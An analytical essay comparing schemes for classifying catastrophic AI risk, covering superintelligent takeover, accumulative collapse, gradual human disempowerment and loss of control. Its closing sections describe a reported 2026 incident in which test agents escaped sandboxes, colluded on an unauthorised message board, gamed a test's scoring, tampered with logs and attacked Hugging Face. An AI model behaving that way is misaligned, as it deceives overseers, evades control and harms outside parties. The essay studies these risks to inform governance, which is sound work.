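Suppose that in 2100 people are alive and fairly comfortable, but AI systems make every important decision and nobody can take that power back. Sienicki and Sienicki would call this permanent human disempowerment, and an outcome scheme needs no further information to classify it. This could have happened in a single week, when one very capable system seized control, or over fifty years, as companies and governments handed over one job after another. Better tests might have caught the dangerous system but would not have stopped the slow handover.

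*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three forms the outcome can take, which the philosopher Adam Bales distinguished in 2024. AI systems might actively exercise power over people (domination), weaken people's ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). The comfortable people of 2100 are disenfranchised, but they may be able to get most of what they want. The paper also argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, in which case their independence wouldn't be a loss.

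### Decisive and accumulative risks

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes pathways by how the damage develops. In a decisive pathway, a superintelligence causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently reduces humanity's potential. In an accumulative pathway, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

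Kasirzadeh's main example of a decisive risk is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It relies on two claims. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different final goals would have similar reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources. The superintelligence might therefore kill people to stop them from switching it off, and turn what remained into paperclips. Each computer it took over would make it better at taking over others. She sees no check on a superintelligence similar to the shortage of prey that eventually limits predators.

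Her accumulative example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Countries can't coordinate a response because they are busy with their own crises and few people trust what they hear. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

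This scenario would appear under "cyberattack" in a list of causes, although a healthier society might have survived the same blackout. In Arnscheidt and colleagues' terms, years of smaller harms had lowered the ridge before the attack pushed the ball over it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can become global, but the world economy recovered, so it does little to show that a global crisis would be irreversible.

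She also responds to the objection that accumulative risks are too complex to predict. She argues that this complexity is a reason to monitor how harms combine and to look for early signs that society is approaching a critical threshold. But she leaves others to set the thresholds. Until someone does, a regulator would have trouble telling whether society was close to collapse or going through a difficult period.

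Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI to address decisive risks, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do. She thinks the world needs both approaches. She also argues that harms such as surveillance and disinformation, which researchers usually treat separately from existential risk, could be early steps towards an existential catastrophe.

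### Gradual disempowerment

The accumulative pathway still ends with a trigger. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that doesn't need one. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people vote, choose what to buy and protest, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
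3. If AI takes over the work and thought, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards behaviour that harms people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. These systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one makes it harder to keep influence in the rest.
6. People may eventually be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

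Companies mostly make what people want because people earn money by working and then spend it. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did the work, most of the money now paid for labour would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what they want.

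Governments similarly depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits with today's oil states, which can be less attentive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Automating the police would remove another restraint on the state, the officers' ability to refuse orders.

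Competition drives the process. A company that had a person check every decision might lose customers to a faster rival, and a country that kept human generals might fear a neighbour that didn't. The main difference from the paperclip story is that nobody has to want the final result, and every AI system might do exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

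They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose, for illustration, that people receive all the income at first, and then their total income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. Their share falls to 2%. They may be satisfied with their higher income, but AI systems can outbid them for land and energy. If those prices rise far enough, the disempowerment becomes absolute.

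| | Decisive takeover | Accumulative collapse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | One superintelligence with a harmful goal | Many AI systems doing separate kinds of damage | Companies and governments replacing people |
| Triggering event | The superintelligence acts | A shock, such as a blackout | None needed |
| Likely outcome | Extinction or disempowerment | Unrecovered collapse | Disempowerment, possibly followed by extinction |
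| A measure that might help | Test and contain advanced systems | Strengthen power grids and public trust | Keep people in decisions that matter |

### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not stop the process even if they noticed it, because companies that profit from replacing people would use some of those profits to influence voters and politicians. They give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape laws and attitudes. Many governments did eventually restrict smoking, however, so the example also supports the view that people would stop the process.

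A healthy government might be able to correct an unhealthy economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economic problem becomes a political one. This is a good reason to protect democratic institutions before relying on them so heavily, though it doesn't show that redistribution would fail.

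*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes entities called A-corps for AI agents, considers whether A-corps would hasten disempowerment by accumulating resources. It argues that governments could tax and redistribute the A-corps' wealth, and that people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that voting might continue, but expect it to matter less if politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

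*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines what would make an AI respect the law. It argues that rights to trade and own property protect people only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the agreement. On its model, institutions are enough only if

D + K > S

where D is what the AI would lose by doing without people, K is what a conflict would cost it, and S is the share of resources that people need. (The letters here are simplified.) Suppose S is 10, D is 8 and K is 5. The law holds, because 13 is more than 10. If AI no longer needs human help, D falls to 0 and the law fails, because 5 is less than 10.

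The result assumes that the AI wants the resources people have. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* concedes that this depends partly on whether AI systems would have insatiable goals. If their wants were limited, economic growth could let them leave people enough while giving up little. The model is also a better fit for a world in which AI systems choose whether to obey the law than for one in which they obey their owners and the owners stop needing everyone else.

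Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader criticism of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. He thinks they treat technology as the main force in history and society as something it acts upon. In their accounts, feedback loops only make matters worse, and people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He objects that real societies argue, organise and fight, and that they also react to what they expect. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. People who expect AI to take their jobs may likewise revolt long before it could.

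This is a strong objection to the smooth decline in the gradual scenarios, though Jedlička overstates it slightly, since Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative pathway includes temporary recoveries. It is less clear that conflict would make disempowerment less likely, because protests might force a government to slow down or frighten it into automating its police sooner. Jedlička concludes that AI's future could branch, reverse or change suddenly, and that people's expectations of advanced AI may cause the worst disruption.

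Current evidence covers only the start of the process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 experts wrote for governments, describes a study in which doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. It also finds no effect of AI on overall employment so far, though demand for junior workers may be falling in some occupations, such as writing. It considers it highly speculative that many small losses of autonomy could add up to a wider social breakdown.

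*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in real conversations with AI models, meaning cases in which relying on AI distorts a person's view of reality or leads them to judgements that aren't truly their own. Accepting an AI's advice doesn't count by itself, since people also defer to doctors and mechanics. According to the paper, the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe is more permanent and structural than these individual cases. The paper also says that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone, which would give societies some time to see how influence shifts.

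### From pathways to systemic risks

Early process schemes for AI mostly left out this kind of social change. In 2016 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy classified the pathways by which an AI could become dangerous. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) summarises his scheme, which records whether the danger arises before or after deployment and whether its causes are external or internal. The external causes are deliberate design, mistakes and the environment, and the internal cause is the AI becoming dangerous independently, for instance by modifying itself. The two times and four causes combine to give eight pathways.

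All eight explain how a single system becomes dangerous. They leave out the possibility that thousands of harmless systems could together cause harm.

In a 2019 article for the website Lawfare, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that discussions of AI usually sorted risks into misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which a system does something its designers didn't intend. Both categories draw attention to the last step in a causal chain. They added structural risks, which come from the way AI changes the situation people are in. For example, better sensors and data analysis might help a country locate its enemy's nuclear forces. Even if the sensors worked perfectly and nobody misused them, the enemy might fear for its weapons and decide to fire them early in a crisis.

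In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell sorted large-scale AI risks by who was accountable. Their classes included harms for which responsibility was shared too widely for anyone to be clearly at fault, harms that were bigger or worse than the creators expected, and harms to which the creators were indifferent. This classification would be more useful to a court than to a power company, which needs to know how damage might spread.

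The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses categories much like those of Zwetsloot and Dafoe. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which result from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. Scams and cyberattacks belong under malicious use, unreliable advice under malfunctions, and job losses under systemic risks.

Loss of control is divided between two of these categories. The section on malfunctions covers active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. This requires systems that have the necessary abilities, tend to use them harmfully, and operate in a setting that gives them the opportunity. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer govern themselves. The report discusses related risks to human autonomy under systemic risks. An official who read only the section on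 malfunctions could therefore miss the pathway that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even though it leads to the same outcome.

### Coding one risk in two ways

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 74 documents that classify AI risks and extracted 1,725 entries from them. They maintain the results as a public database at MIT. They found that writers often use one word for different problems. "Privacy", for instance, can refer to a model leaking personal data from its training material or to government surveillance.

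They classify the entries with two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records who or what causes the risk (a human, an AI, or another source), whether the result is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven areas:

- Discrimination and toxic content
- Privacy and security
- Misinformation
- Malicious actors and misuse
- Human-computer interaction
- Socioeconomic and environmental harm
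- Failures and limitations of AI systems

Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 entries (86%) by cause and 1,506 (87%) by domain. Most of the others were too vague or did not describe a risk.

Suppose a hospital's managers order doctors to accept an AI's diagnoses. The risk belongs in the domain of human-computer interaction, under loss of human agency and autonomy, and its causal code is human, intentional and post-deployment. If an AI assistant instead learned, without anyone planning it, to keep its users from making their own decisions, the domain would be the same, but the causal code would be AI, unintentional and post-deployment. The hospital could fix the first problem by changing its order, but fixing the second might require retraining the assistant.

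A single causal code can also cover very different harms, so each taxonomy separates cases that the other groups together. Using AI to imitate a relative's voice for a scam and using it to develop a weapon would both count as human, intentional and post-deployment.

Neither classifies risks by outcome the way Ord's scheme does. The domains mix kinds of harm with kinds of cause, since "malicious actors" describes who is responsible, and they don't show whether the harm is permanent. "Intentional" is also unusually broad here, covering any expected result of pursuing a goal. A company that knows its product will put people out of work may therefore cause that harm intentionally, even if it regrets it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would call the same harm foreseen but unintended.

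The database's 1,725 entries come from lists that overlap heavily, so they cover fewer than 1,725 separate risks. About 21% of the coded entries give the source of the risk as "other", because the original document was unclear or the risk came from people and AI acting together. Only 7% of the documents mention risks that arise when several AI agents interact. That percentage reflects what researchers have written about, which may have little to do with how likely such risks are.

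### Dimensions, pathways and barriers

Chin records more about each risk, using seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What it records |
|---|---|
| Intent | Whether someone means to do harm |
| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something we don't want or fails at something we do |
| Entity | Whether the risk comes from humans, AI or both |
| Polarity | Whether it involves one agent or several |
| Linearity | Whether causes lead to effects in a simple chain or through feedback loops |
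| Reach | Whether it mainly affects those involved or spills over to others |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one |

The last three are easy to confuse. If automation causes mass unemployment, the unemployment is a first-order effect, and political unrest among the unemployed is a second-order one. The unrest might develop in a simple chain or through a feedback loop, and it might or might not affect people who had nothing to do with AI.

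Chin applies the dimensions to six catastrophic risks, two of which are sudden and gradual loss of control. He classifies weapons that use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials as an intentional, competent, human risk that involves a single agent, follows a linear path, has an internal reach and does first-order harm. Classifying a risk still requires judgement, even with seven dimensions. Most of these codes are sensible, but the victims of a biological attack are rarely involved in preparing it, so its reach seems external by his own definition.

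He also traces how each risk could lead to harm. In the biological case, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Calling the capability a hazard suits companies that test their models for it. A hospital manager would be more likely to call the pathogen the hazard, because it makes patients ill.

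The dimensions suggest measures that work for many risks, such as checking who a company's customers are when the danger is deliberate misuse, while the pathways show where to intervene in one scenario. Chin counts several million deaths as catastrophic, far below the usual threshold of a tenth of humanity, so his pathways can end in outcomes much less severe than human extinction.

Sienicki and Sienicki start with four possible sources of danger: AI systems with harmful goals, harmful use by people, failures within organisations, and competition that leads to unsafe deployment. They then focus on the steps that would still have to follow. If the pathway involves a catastrophe, the harm would have to spread widely, continue despite attempts to stop it, and prevent people from recovering. Gradual disempowerment has a shorter sequence, in which AI acquires authority, people lose meaningful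 influence, and they then lose every realistic way of regaining it.

Each step in a pathway to catastrophe needs its own evidence. A model deceiving its testers is evidence about the start of a pathway, but it is almost no evidence about whether survivors could rebuild. Evidence that people would survive a disaster also gives little reassurance about a future in which they live comfortably but have no power.

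Several pathways depend on whether control keeps up with what AI can do. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap at time *t* as

G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t)

where C<sub>AI</sub> is the capability of AI systems to affect the world and C<sub>control</sub> is people's capacity to understand, restrain and interrupt them. If C<sub>AI</sub> grows faster, the gap widens. But we have no unit in which to measure both, so the subtraction is only a picture, much like the formula that multiplies hazard, vulnerability and exposure. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a widening gap may still be safe if the safeguards began with plenty to spare, and that a constant gap may already be dangerous.

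### Risks and sources in the EU's code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Chin reports that it lists four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code lists the sources of these risks separately.

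It sorts the sources into a model's capabilities, its propensities, and its affordances and other conditions. Capabilities are what the model can do, such as carrying out long tasks alone. Propensities are how it tends to behave, for example whether it deceives people. Affordances include the model's access to tools and the amount of human oversight. The three groups correspond closely to the abilities, tendencies and opportunities that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers necessary for active loss of control.

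Separating sources from risks is useful because one source can contribute to several risks. A model that is good at avoiding oversight might make both a cyberattack and a loss of control more likely, so a company can study that ability once and use the result in both assessments. The separation also discourages people from treating a source as a disaster in itself. A capable model with no access to tools and no tendency to deceive may pose little risk, though the risk may grow if someone connects it to the internet.

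The four risks differ in kind, however, since loss of control is close to an outcome, while manipulation and cyber offence are things that people or AI systems do. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Gradual disempowerment might not fit this description, because a government might be able to switch off any one model but be unable to manage if it switched them all off. The code also asks companies to look for systemic risks beyond the four, and gradual disempowerment might be one.

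The word "systemic" adds to the confusion, because two lists of systemic risks could have hardly anything in common if they used different definitions. The EU uses the word for large-scale harm from the most capable models, including a terrorist attack using them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies such an attack as malicious use and reserves "systemic" for the effects of widespread use of AI, such as unemployment.

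### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the models escaped OpenAI's control by hacking. OpenAI and outside investigators published separate technical reports on the same day in August.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI testing organisation METR, found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI and wrote the report. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that about 1,200 agents had been working in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them apart.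 Within four hours, they found a way to cheat throughout the test they were taking, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

Greenblatt adds that these efforts included attempts to tamper with logs and that OpenAI defined the incident as the period from 7 to 13 July.

The table classifies the breach under several schemes. It is an illustration, not a finding of METR or OpenAI.

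| Scheme | How it might classify the breach |
|---|---|
| Ord's outcomes | No entry |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Prevention failed, but the harm did not become global |
| Avin and colleagues | Damage to a digital system, with information spreading between agents through a network |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A malfunction that fell short of lasting loss of control |
| Slattery and colleagues | Caused by AI, during testing |
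| Chin | Several agents, with harm to an outside company |

Under an outcome scheme, July 2026 looks almost the same as a month in which nothing happened, because humanity survived, civilisation continued, and people kept control of their future. This is accurate, but a researcher who waited for an outcome would learn nothing from the event. The nuclear false alarms that Barrett and colleagues studied would be classified the same way because they ended harmlessly, yet they are among the best evidence of how an accidental war might start.

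A process scheme records what failed. OpenAI had put each of the 1,200 agents in its own sandbox, but the message board let them share what they had discovered. The barriers therefore failed together rather than one at a time, much like the ten safety techniques that Dung and Mai imagine failing at once. Sealing each sandbox more tightly would help, but OpenAI would also need to look for communication between them.

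The breach also makes part of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* out of date. The report used evidence from before December 2025 and assessed that agents reliably failed at long tasks and lost track of their progress. Seven months after that cutoff, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack over several days.

The breach gives us evidence about the early steps of a pathway but very little about the later ones. The agents were trying to score well on a test, and the investigators found nothing to suggest that they could have resisted a determined effort to shut them down.

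### Is AI still an unseen risk?

In 2020, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classified the origin of an AI agent that kills humans as unseen. This is reasonable if a few developers build the system without realising how dangerous it is.

It fits less well now, because the scheme depends on what the people doing the work know, and AI developers now know a great deal about this danger. Most of the leading ones test new models for abilities that could undermine human control. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. If one of these companies lost control of a system today, the event would count as an accident under Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' definitions, meaning a harm that a few people foresaw but didn't intend.

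Whether the harm from the Hugging Face attack counts as foreseen depends on how specifically we describe it. OpenAI arguably foresaw that an agent might escape from a test, but not that agents in separate sandboxes would organise an attack together. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators for Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. If someone whose job is to study such behaviour was surprised, many developers probably were too.

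How people classify an AI risk affects which precautions make sense. Failsafe systems and insurance suit accidents and work best when people know what might go wrong, while cautious rules for new kinds of research can help even when people don't know. A company testing a thousand agents at once for the first time has reasons to use both.

Other AI pathways have never fitted the class. A criminal who uses AI to build a weapon creates a malicious risk. Gradual disempowerment needs millions of people to take part, so it would have been a latent risk while nobody foresaw it. Now that researchers have described it in detail, it is closer to a commons risk, because each company or country may gain by replacing people even if it would prefer that the others stopped.

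Moving AI from the unseen class to the accident class also makes its developers easier to blame, which gives them a reason to hide what they know. METR states that, except where its report says otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. But METR could check this only because OpenAI had given it access.
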